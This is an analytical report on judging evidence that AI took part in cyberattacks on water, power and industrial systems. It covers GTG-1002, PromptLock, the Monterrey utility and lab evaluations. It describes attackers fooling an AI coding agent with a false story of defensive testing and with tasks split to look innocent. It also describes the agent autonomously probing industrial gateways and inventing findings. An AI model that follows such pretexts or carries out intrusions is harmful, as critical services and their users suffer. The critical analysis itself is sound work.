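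American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which governs how analysts express their own judgements. The text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It fixes the meaning of the common words for probability:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% |
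| unlikely | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely | 55–80% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| almost certain | 95–99% |

Probability is how likely an event is, while confidence describes how good the basis for that judgement is, including the amount and quality of the sources. A person can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. It also requires them to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and to consider other explanations.

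The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so two agencies that both write "high confidence" may mean different things. Private companies use the same phrase and don't have to follow the directive.

Suppose a security company with a good record writes, "We assess with high confidence that a state-backed group used an autonomous AI agent to reach a utility's pump controllers, and further attacks are likely." The company has connection records from a server the attackers rented and scripts that look machine-written. The utility has found matching logins in its own records.

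Under the Admiralty code, the company gets a B, "usually reliable". The sentence makes several claims, which need separate numbers. The break-in gets a 1 because two separate sets of records agree. The use of AI gets a 3 because the scripts are consistent with it but prove little. "Autonomous" and "state-backed" each get a 6 because the company has published nothing relevant to either. The last clause gets no grade because it is a forecast, and the code was not made for forecasts.

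Under Directive 203, the company would have to rewrite the sentence, perhaps as follows: "An intruder logged in to the pump controllers. The intruder probably used AI to write the scripts. We have low confidence in that judgement, because we recovered the scripts but no prompts. We do not know whether a person or an AI chose the steps. The group is likely to attack another utility within a year." From this version, the utility's neighbours can learn what the company knows and see that its claim of autonomy was a guess.

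### What would prove that an AI took part

Investigators can find four main kinds of evidence that an attacker used AI. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Logs held by the AI provider | Which account used the model, what it asked, what the model did and when | Human work and ordinary software outside the model |
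| Recovered prompts or transcripts | What a person asked for and how the model responded, in the part recovered | Missing sessions, and whether anyone edited the files |
| Model calls inside malware | That the program asks a model for code or decisions when it runs | Whether it ever ran against a victim, and how far its fixed prompts dictate the result |
| Style of the code | That a model may have written some of it | Who ran the code, who chose the target and who decided each step |

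Provider logs come first because they are the most complete and an attacker cannot easily alter them. But outsiders seldom see them, and they don't exist when the attacker runs a model on their own computer. BeyondMachines' *ESET reports AI-powered ransomware called PromptLock that uses local AI models* makes this point about PromptLock, which sends no requests to any AI company. Finding no trace of an attack in the big providers' logs therefore doesn't rule out the use of AI.

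A reader who distrusts the provider might reasonably rank recovered transcripts first, because a third party can examine them, as Dragos did in the Mexican case. Malware samples are the easiest to check, since anyone with a copy can repeat the analysis. Style is weak evidence that AI wrote the code, because people can also write nonsensical comments like those in the Polish file-erasing script. Even if AI did write the code, that doesn't show that it carried out the attack autonomously, because a person may have copied the code from a chat window and run it by hand.

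To establish autonomy, investigators need to find out whether a human or the model made each decision. The best evidence would be a timestamped log of human instructions and model actions that matches the victim's records. For an attack on a plant, the log should also match the controller's history, so that changes in the process can be traced to the agent's commands.

### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90%

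GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a group that it believes works for the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using Claude Code, a tool in which Claude runs commands on a computer, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group stole data, but Anthropic reported no interference with industrial equipment.

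Anthropic runs the model and could see the requests, so its claim that AI took part is about as well founded as such a claim can be. The evidence for autonomy is weaker. Anthropic bases its 80 to 90% figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and asserts that the pace "proves" the use of an autonomous model. A person couldn't have typed each request at a rate of several a second. But the attackers had built ordinary software around Claude that tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Readers can't tell from the pace alone which choices Claude made and which the attackers had programmed into this software.

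The percentage also depends on whether the work is measured in time or in decisions. In one example in the report, Claude spends one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and using it, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The human share of the time is between 1% and 14%, but the human share of the decisions is much larger. People chose the targets and approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. According to the summary, people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

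Anthropic may have missed some of the human work. It acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, so its data would not include time spent building the software or checking results elsewhere. The attackers probably did a good deal of checking, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate of Claude's share of the hands-on work that Anthropic could see.

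The report contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can search for on their own networks. Security researchers complained about this soon after publication. The report also names no victims and gives no reasons for blaming China, although the summary claims high confidence on that point.

The report partly answers the complaint. Anthropic had notified affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, and had privately shared information with some of them. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, so file fingerprints would have matched tools used by many legitimate testers. But internet addresses could still have been useful, and private sharing doesn't help outsiders check the story.

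On the published evidence, a fair grade would be B2 for the AI's involvement and B3 for the percentage. The attribution to China is closer to B6, because readers have no evidence to test it against. Anthropic's broadest claim, that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", has the least support, since the company concedes in the same sentence that it can see only Claude.

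### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Its analysts had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and named the program PromptLock. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to a freely downloadable OpenAI model, then ran the scripts the model wrote to search, copy and encrypt files.

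ESET (2025) also reported that it had not seen the program used in actual attacks and thought it was a demonstration or unfinished work. In support of this view, the file-destroying function appeared incomplete, and the payment address was one associated with Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, so a ransom would probably never have reached the attackers. But immediately after this caveat in its press release, ESET wrote that "the threat it represents is very real".

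The program came from New York University. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, Md Raz, an NYU doctoral student, said his team had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing a research prototype. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Raz said the program was widely covered because it was presented as "in the wild", which in security means in use outside a laboratory. CyberScoop also used that phrase for ESET's claim, in an article that reported ESET's doubts as well.

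ESET added a note about the university on 3 September and maintained that the samples were the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if "ransomware" describes what a program does, but wrong if it requires a criminal who uses the program for extortion. ESET's technical findings held up because they rested on code that anyone could inspect. The mistake was to infer an attacker from the existence of a tool. PromptLock therefore doesn't count as an AI attack, but it is evidence of capability. Its creators described an attack cycle that ran without human involvement, using prompts they had written in advance.

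### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two people from the company Safe Security completed a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It reported that 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". That figure counts every attack by a gang that uses AI, whether or not the gang used AI in that attack. Yet the executive summary says that AI "drives" 80% of the attacks, and the paper's subtitle calls them "AI-Driven". By that logic, if one gang member asks a chatbot to polish an email, every attack by the gang that year is AI-driven.

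The paper's tables confirm that its 2,272 supposedly AI-driven events are simply all the 2024 attacks by eight gangs, from LockBit's 815 down to FunkSec's 74. The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events, but that is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by the ten gangs in a later table. The other two gangs, Play and Medusa, account for the difference of 539. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by all ten, not of all ransomware attacks.

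The evidence that the eight gangs used AI was also poor. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page whose title calls the gang "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a prediction, so it can't show what happened in 2024. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, found that none of the CISA advisories cited by Siegel and colleagues mentions AI, and that their paper supplied neither a dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled".

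Writers stated the claim more confidently as it spread. An MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* added a prediction to its headline that the remaining 20% would shrink in 2025.

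In the autumn Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT Sloan took it down. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable but much more modest than the title. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the reporter who covered the withdrawal for TechRadar had also written TechRadar's original story about the paper, but neither mentioned nor linked to it.

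The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown. Beaumont says he monitors many of the gangs and that the paper's description of them is untrue, and other incident responders say they have never seen an AI ransomware case. Their testimony is good evidence against AI running whole attacks but weaker evidence about its use in preparation, because a gang that writes its emails or code with a chatbot may leave no trace of that on the victim's computers.

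### Interests and secrecy

Alarm helps sell security products. Safe Security sells AI-driven software for measuring cyber risk, and the withdrawn paper urged executives to adopt AI to manage that risk. Gooding points out that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published it. She also describes a survey sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured worry and provided no evidence of such attacks. Gooding's article appeared on the website of Socket, another security company, so not all the critics are disinterested either.

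An AI developer has mixed motives. Anthropic had to admit that spies had used its product, which is bad publicity, but in the same report it portrays Claude as doing the work of whole teams of hackers and recommends AI for defence. Universities want attention for their research, and Raz called the upload that led to PromptLock's discovery "a stroke of luck".

Yet these organisations hold most of the data, so a reader who dismissed every vendor would have little left to read. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the GTG-1002 activity in Claude's logs, and firms like Dragos see industrial networks that journalists and academics cannot enter. A commercial interest is a reason to examine the evidence more closely. It also helps to check whether the publisher volunteered facts that weaken its own claims. Anthropic disclosed Claude's fabrications, and Frenos pointed out the gaps in the AI-written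 attack plans it had collected.

Publishers can also have good reasons to withhold evidence. Victims may have asked for anonymity, an investigation may still be open, or the details might teach attackers how to avoid detection. The NYU team withheld scripts and model requests because it feared criminals would use them. A water utility may need months to replace a vulnerable controller, and publishing the details before then would expose the utility to attack. But a good reason for secrecy does not give readers more reason to believe the claim. A company can partly make up for this by showing its evidence to a government agency or a competitor, which then states publicly what it examined and what it concluded.

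### Questions to put to any report

- What did the investigators see for themselves, and what did they infer or hear from others?
- Which kind of evidence points to AI, and could a person or an ordinary script have left the same traces?
- Who chose the target, and who approved each step?
- How far into the plant did the intruder get, and did the physical process change?
- If there is a percentage, what exactly did the authors count, and out of what total?
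- Has anyone with separate evidence confirmed the claim, or do all the accounts go back to one source?
- What does the publisher sell or want, and did it report anything that weakens its own case?
- Has the publisher corrected or withdrawn anything since?

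## Reported use of AI against water, power and factory systems

Four reported cases in 2026 came close to being AI attacks on physical machinery. Investigators found AI at work inside a Mexican water utility, and American agencies reported AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, but neither reported that a process stopped. Equipment stopped at American water systems and a British power plant, but nobody has publicly shown that those attackers used AI.

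### The Monterrey water utility

In late February 2026, researchers at the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files belonging to someone who had been breaking into Mexican government bodies since December. The victims included the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, and Gambit asked Dragos to help investigate that intrusion. Most of the roughly 350 items Dragos analysed were attack scripts written by AI, so the evidence that AI took part is unusually good.

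The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. From then on, Claude did much of the technical work, planning steps, writing and running tools, and rewriting them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models had a smaller part, sorting the collected data and writing up the results in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. A second program, for controlling the computers the attacker had taken over, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

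During the search, Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. Although nobody had mentioned industrial equipment to Claude, it identified the server as a route towards the operational technology (OT) network, rated it as a valuable target and found that a single password protected its login page. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had entered the OT network, and it reports no effect on water or drainage.

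Although Dragos advertises its full report on the case with what the AI did "without being asked", the attack was not AI-initiated. The attacker had asked for a survey of the whole network, and picking out the most valuable systems is a normal part of such a survey. Dragos's finding still matters because the attacker had no earlier plan to target industrial equipment, showed no real knowledge of it, and might have ignored the server without Claude.

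Whether the attack was AI-assisted or AI-executed is less clear. Dragos uses "AI-assisted" in the title of its report but calls Claude the "primary technical executor" in its article. The intrusion into the office network was close to AI-executed, since Claude chose and performed so many of the steps. How to classify the attempt on the gateway depends on whether the person approved the password guessing beforehand or found out about it later, which Dragos does not say in its article.

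The failed login is weak evidence about Claude's skill with industrial equipment, because a good password stops experts as well as beginners. Claude never reached the harder problem of disrupting an industrial process. The server's web page offered monitoring and control of industrial equipment, so the right password might have given the attacker some influence over pumps or valves, though Dragos does not specify how much in its article.

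The article's conclusion that the OT network was not breached seems fairly reliable, though it rests on evidence from the attacker's side and the article mentions no inspection of the utility's own controllers. Claude kept revising its tools based on what had worked, so a successful login would probably have left traces in the later scripts.

Dragos' claims about speed are less certain. It estimates that AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours, and that Claude found the gateway within hours when a person would typically have needed much longer. Both estimates rely on an expert's judgement of how long such work normally takes, since nobody timed a human attacker on the same network. Dragos also concludes that defences based only on prevention will become less effective, and recommends industrial network monitoring, which it sells. In Monterrey, however, a preventive measure, the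 password, kept the attacker out.

The attacker's identity is still unknown. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker consistently used Spanish and that Dragos found no link to any known state or criminal group. Accounts differ on the size of the wider campaign. Dragos counts 11 government organisations besides the utility, while Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* gives nine agencies.

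### The advisory on Siemens controllers

The joint advisory of 19 August (AA26-231A) covers many possible victims but gives far less detail about each. According to the NSA and its four partner agencies, attackers use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers that are exposed or poorly protected. They log in to controllers whose owners kept the default password or barely configured one, then run scripts that resemble ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change the controller's memory, configuration and program. The agencies list manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the main targets.

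The attackers used AI to write and quickly revise the scripts. Nothing in the advisory suggests that an AI chose the targets or ran the operation, so the activity it describes is AI-assisted. The agencies say the attackers reached the controllers and wrote values to memory. The advisory names no victim and describes no physical effect. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary by an infrastructure security centre at George Mason University, also describes the activity as reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

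The agencies don't explain how they concluded that the code was "AI-generated", and they publish no script, prompt or record from an AI company. They may have strong evidence, such as a tip from an AI provider, or they may have inferred it from the style of the code, which would be much weaker. Five agencies signed the advisory, but a joint document counts as one source. They advise owners to watch for connections that look like "automated scripting rather than human operators", but this wouldn't show whether AI wrote the script, because a person's script would produce the same pattern.

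The agencies also say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that such an attack takes, but they offer no measurement. The claim is open to some doubt because the scripts in the advisory rely on Snap7, a free library that already handles communication with Siemens controllers. Programmers who use it don't have to work out the protocol, so part of the difficulty had already been removed without AI. AI may still have helped people who can't program, but the agencies don't say who the attackers are, so nobody can tell how many of them couldn't program.

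Siemens, the NSA and the White House did not respond to Greig's requests for comment. The one outside expert he quotes, Brian Proctor, accepts the agencies' account. Proctor thinks AI has shortened the step from a published software flaw to a working script, so that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". That would matter most for attacks that depend on software flaws, which the attackers who had hit American water systems three weeks earlier did not need.

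### The attacks on American water systems

On a Monday morning in late July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's treatment plant had stopped working, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota were hit on 26 and 27 July. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an alert on 30 July. According to Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, the attackers reached Rockwell controllers over the open internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which left the utilities unable to monitor or control their equipment.

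No published evidence shows that AI had a role. The attackers didn't need it, since they only had to find exposed controllers and change a few settings on each. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*, a late November report on research by the security company Securin, says the attackers got in without exploiting conventional software flaws. As in Poland, the speed of the campaign doesn't indicate that AI was used.

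Neither the water attacks nor the British power plant incident is a known example of AI making old weaknesses easier to exploit, though some coverage implies that they are. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) opens with the general claim that AI is having this effect, then presents the two incidents as the news behind it. The general claim may well be right, and the August advisory supports it.

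No agency has reported an Iranian campaign that used AI to interrupt water supplies, but readers may infer one from what happened between April and August. In April, American agencies reported that Iran-affiliated hackers were disrupting industrial controllers. In July, attackers disrupted water systems, and in August the agencies reported AI-written scripts for industrial controllers. The August advisory doesn't mention Iran or any July victim. It covers Siemens controllers, and the scripts it describes use a Siemens protocol, so they would not have worked on the Rockwell controllers in Minnesota. The same people could have had AI write other scripts for Rockwell equipment, but that is a guess.

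The attackers reached the controllers and in some places changed how the plants ran. In Braham, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days, and the outage used only about 3% of that. Fortune's full headline for an Associated Press story, Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026), still credits the tower alone with saving the town.

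The Hacker News reports that Braham asked people to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. But according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*, the state health department said it knew of no utility that had asked residents to change their water use. The department may not have heard about Braham's request yet.

In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. They disconnected the controllers from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept services running, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely.

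The most serious effect with a named location was in Clayton County, Georgia. A disruption at a pumping station there caused a sharp drop in water pressure, according to Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, a Vietnamese article based largely on work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The county told residents to boil their water. This is a precaution against untreated groundwater, which can seep into pipes at low pressure, and doesn't mean that anyone drank contaminated water. The FBI also received reports of flooding, but the coverage of its alert doesn't include the locations.

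The number of victims depends on whether one counts states, utilities, water systems or controllers. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) refers in its text to seven utility companies, apparently a slip for the seven states in its headline. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* cites an ABC News report that the number of states had risen to at least 12 by 4 August. On 26 August Kovacs (2026), in *CISA*, reported the agency's figure of about 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted in July. A day later TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* also described them as more than 100 exposed controllers. The two counts are not equivalent, because one water system can have many controllers, as Plymouth's 16 affected sites show. "Targeted" also includes systems where the attackers changed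 nothing important.

CSIS could locate only 55 of the victims from public information. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces the state totals, which list 36 in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, together more than 80% of the 55. These two states may have been hit hardest, or they may have disclosed the most. Disclosure was limited even in Minnesota, where state law keeps reports of individual attacks confidential. The public knows details about four cities there because those cities chose to share them.

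Even so, the campaign belongs in the record of physical cyberattacks. It would be the eighth confirmed event under the rule that gave seven up to the end of 2025. It counts as one event regardless of how many towns it reached, and the disruption in Clayton County would place it among the attacks that interrupted a public supply. The intruders took control from the operators, and the effects then depended on the pumps, tanks and staff at each site.

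### Was Iran responsible?

Officials suspected Iran from the start. On 7 April the EPA (2026) had announced a joint advisory on Iranian-affiliated attacks that had already disrupted some water systems, and the agencies updated it on 22 July, four days before the attacks in Minnesota. By the end of July, American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely responsible, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% if the officials were using the word in its official sense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), published on 10 August, says more firmly that the agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

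The public case against Iran depends mainly on motive and on the attacks' resemblance to other Iranian attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS that she would be "shocked" if Iran wasn't behind the attacks. She said the government had warned about Iranian attacks on the same kind of equipment a week before, and that investigators also ask whether a suspect has a reason to act now. The United States and Iran were at war, and Minnesota's authorities had detected no ransom demand, which makes ordinary extortion less likely. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* also cites Iran's earlier attacks on Israeli water systems and a claim of responsibility by CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to have links to the Revolutionary Guard.

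None of this is conclusive. CSIS itself warns that Iranian groups exaggerate what they have done, so a claim of responsibility is weak evidence. Resemblance can also mislead, because anyone who read the description of the Iranian campaign that the agencies had already published could have imitated the attacks. Turan reports that investigators were considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. Engadget describes a WaterISAC memo that ties the Minnesota attacks to Iran, but the memo relays a state intelligence centre's comparison of the attacks with CISA's April warning, so it adds no evidence beyond the resemblance.

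Writers differ on how certain it is that Iran was responsible. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, treats Iranian responsibility as settled, whereas TechRadar still called the attribution uncertain nine days later. In late November, a Blaze Media opinion column, *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026), said that investigators had still not definitively identified the attackers. Iran is by far the best explanation on the public evidence, but proof of Iranian responsibility would not show that the attackers used AI.

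### The British power plant

On 22 August The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. A government spokesperson confirmed part of the story, telling reporters that it referred to "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and that the wider energy system had never been at risk (The Irish Times, 2026). The four days and the link to Iran come from The Telegraph and its sources. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) repeats the newspaper's statement that the incident had been reported to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

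No account gives evidence that AI had a role. It is also unclear how far the attackers got. They may have interfered with the plant's controllers, or the owner may have shut the plant down as a precaution after finding them in an office network. A four-day outage would fit either. The security company TrendAI acknowledges in *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* that many technical details are unknown, and Cyber Daily reported in *Powerless* (2026) on 25 August that the exact cause was still unclear. Other newspapers soon ran the story, but they add little to the original report unless they had their own sources.

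SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* infers from the delay of several weeks before the story came out that the plant was small and that the authorities wanted to keep the attack quiet. The government's statement supports the first inference. The second is weaker, because small generators often go offline for maintenance and faults, so an outage at one might go unnoticed without any effort at secrecy.

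The incident won't count as a confirmed physical attack until the government or the plant's owner says that an intruder used the control system to stop the plant. The supposed link to Iran is based partly on the outage happening around the same time as the American water attacks. Many people were looking for Iranian attacks in July, which made them more likely to mistake a coincidence for a connection.

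### The November warning and later findings

*FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026), published by the American radio station NewsRadio 1360 KKTX on 23 November, presents an FBI warning about rising threats to water systems as news. It relays a report by the broadcaster NewsNation, and the details match the alert of 30 July: attacks in at least seven states, with pressure loss and flooding. A new FBI assessment in November would very likely have given a higher number, because journalists had reported at least 12 states by early August. The article describes no new incident and most likely repeats the July alert, so anyone counting attacks should not treat it as a second wave.

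The article doesn't mention AI either, although the keywords in the page's code include "ai-assisted". That label probably refers to how the station produced the article, but an automated search for AI-assisted attacks on water systems could still return the article.

Securin's research, also published in November, found that 791 Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers were still reachable over the internet on 17 November, almost four months after the attacks. Báo Mới names that model as one of the two that the attackers concentrated on. TechRadar's article also cites research by another security company, Forescout, which found that seven in ten exposed units used mobile networks, often through modems that contractors had installed without proper records, so some owners may not know they have a modem to disconnect.

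Securin also found that official warnings often didn't match actual attacks. The manufacturer Advantech had the most critical software flaws in the study, but none appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Unitronics, which made the controllers compromised in 2023, had only two relevant advisories. If most intruders get in through weak passwords and forgotten modems, AI that turns published flaws into working scripts will not add much to the risk at small waterworks. AI that searches for exposed equipment and tries passwords could add more, and Claude did both inside the Monterrey network.

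### Has an AI-executed attack caused a physical effect?

The table adds the French attack of October 2026, because of its possible link to Claude.

| Case | AI's role | Depth | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January | close to AI-executed in the office network; human approval of the attempt on the gateway unknown | login page of an industrial gateway | none reported |
| Siemens controllers, August advisory | AI-assisted, on the agencies' word | controllers | none reported |
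| American water systems, July | none shown | controllers and process | confirmed: pumps stopped, pressure lost, flooding |
| British power plant, July | none shown | unknown | four-day shutdown reported; government confirms only an incident |
| French businesses, October | possible link, unproven | process | refrigeration failed, food spoiled, fires |

As of early December 2026, no publicly reported case involves both an attack carried out by AI and a confirmed physical effect. The best evidence of AI carrying out an attack comes from Monterrey, where the attempt to reach industrial equipment failed at a login page. The American water attacks have the best-documented physical effects, but nobody has produced a prompt, log or script that suggests AI was used. Neither the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 nor the break-in at Hugging Face involved machinery.

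This finding covers only public evidence, which is thin for the water attacks. A controller records at most that someone changed its password, not whether the command came from a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent. Small utilities keep few other records, and a hurried recovery can erase them, as it did in Poland. If the attackers in July used an AI agent, the victims probably couldn't tell. Proof would have to come from the attackers' own files, as it did in Mexico, or from an AI company's logs.

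The French case is probably the most likely to change the answer. If the link to Claude is real, Anthropic may have logs of the attackers' requests, and investigators could compare when those requests were made with when the refrigeration failed.

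## Tests of AI agents on simulated plants and real controllers

There is no public case of an AI-executed attack that had a physical effect, so the best evidence that one is possible comes from laboratories. Researchers have asked AI models to write attack plans, tested agents in simulated networks, and connected agents to real industrial controllers. In the tests closest to physical machinery, researchers tend to give the agent access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

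### Attack plans judged in a simulator

Of the studies in this section, the one Frenos published in October 2026 was the furthest from real machinery. The company asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems and counted 16,980 tests. According to Yeni Şafak, 13,884 of these covered only a single decision, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 were runs in a simulator.

Key4biz's Italian article *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the clearest press account of Frenos's method. For each plan, Frenos gave the model a description of the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a working sequence. The researchers counted the plan as successful if it would have reached the goal in their simulation.

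This measures whether a model can put the right actions in the right order, but not whether it could find the target, break in, or notice that the real plant differs from the description. A simulator can check only the obstacles its makers thought to include. With 576 simulator runs for 2,520 plans, Frenos must have either judged most plans without a separate run or counted those runs elsewhere. Neither Key4biz nor Yeni Şafak explains which.

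Press reports also disagreed about which models did well. Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026) said that three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, then that three models "at the frontier of capabilities" managed only 17.9 to 31.9%. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) took this to mean that the most advanced models had done worse than the three with success rates of roughly 90%.

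Key4biz reports that Frenos tested ten models, six of them frontier models. Three of the six scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%, and the other three scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The other four models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The best non-American one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. If every model made the same number of attempts, the average for all ten was between 38% and 43%, so "90% of attempts" applies only to the top three.

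The frontier models' scores differ by up to 75 percentage points, and the reason is unclear. The weaker three may have planned badly or refused to help. Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't repeat the test on them. Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in their safeguards. That explanation seems wrong, because strong safeguards would have lowered a model's score, and the three highest scores went to commercial models.

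Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Coverage can be much higher than consistency. For example, a model that succeeds 18% of the time on every path and gets five attempts at each would solve about 63% of the paths at least once (1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63). Coverage matters more if an attacker can check plans on a copy of the plant, since only one plan has to work, while consistency matters more if the attacker has to act on the first plan.

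Sabin's headline overstates the study, which tested planning, not hacking. A single round of tests also can't show that AI is "getting better" at anything. The headlines also omit the information that Frenos supplied and the gaps it found in the plans. Key4biz points out that a competent person could catch and correct such errors. The study is therefore better evidence about AI-assisted attacks, where a person reviews the plan, than about agents that act on their own.

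### How quickly a negative result expired

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology.

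In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of that range, so its failure was hardly evidence about industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned against concluding from it that skill at attacking offices doesn't carry over to industrial systems.

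Within about a month, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model. It reported in May that this checkpoint had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that big jumps in capability don't always require the release of a new model. Anyone who had cited the April failure as a limit of Mythos Preview would have been wrong by May.

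The change is also less certain because the samples are small. If AISI made ten attempts at Cooling Tower in April, the older checkpoint may already have been able to finish it occasionally, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap.

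To count a failure against a forecast, a reader needs to know the test's date, the exact model version, the budget and the point where the model stopped. Successes stay relevant for longer, since later results won't change the fact that an AI has completed the Cooling Tower range. Failures will probably continue to become outdated quickly, because AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every few months.

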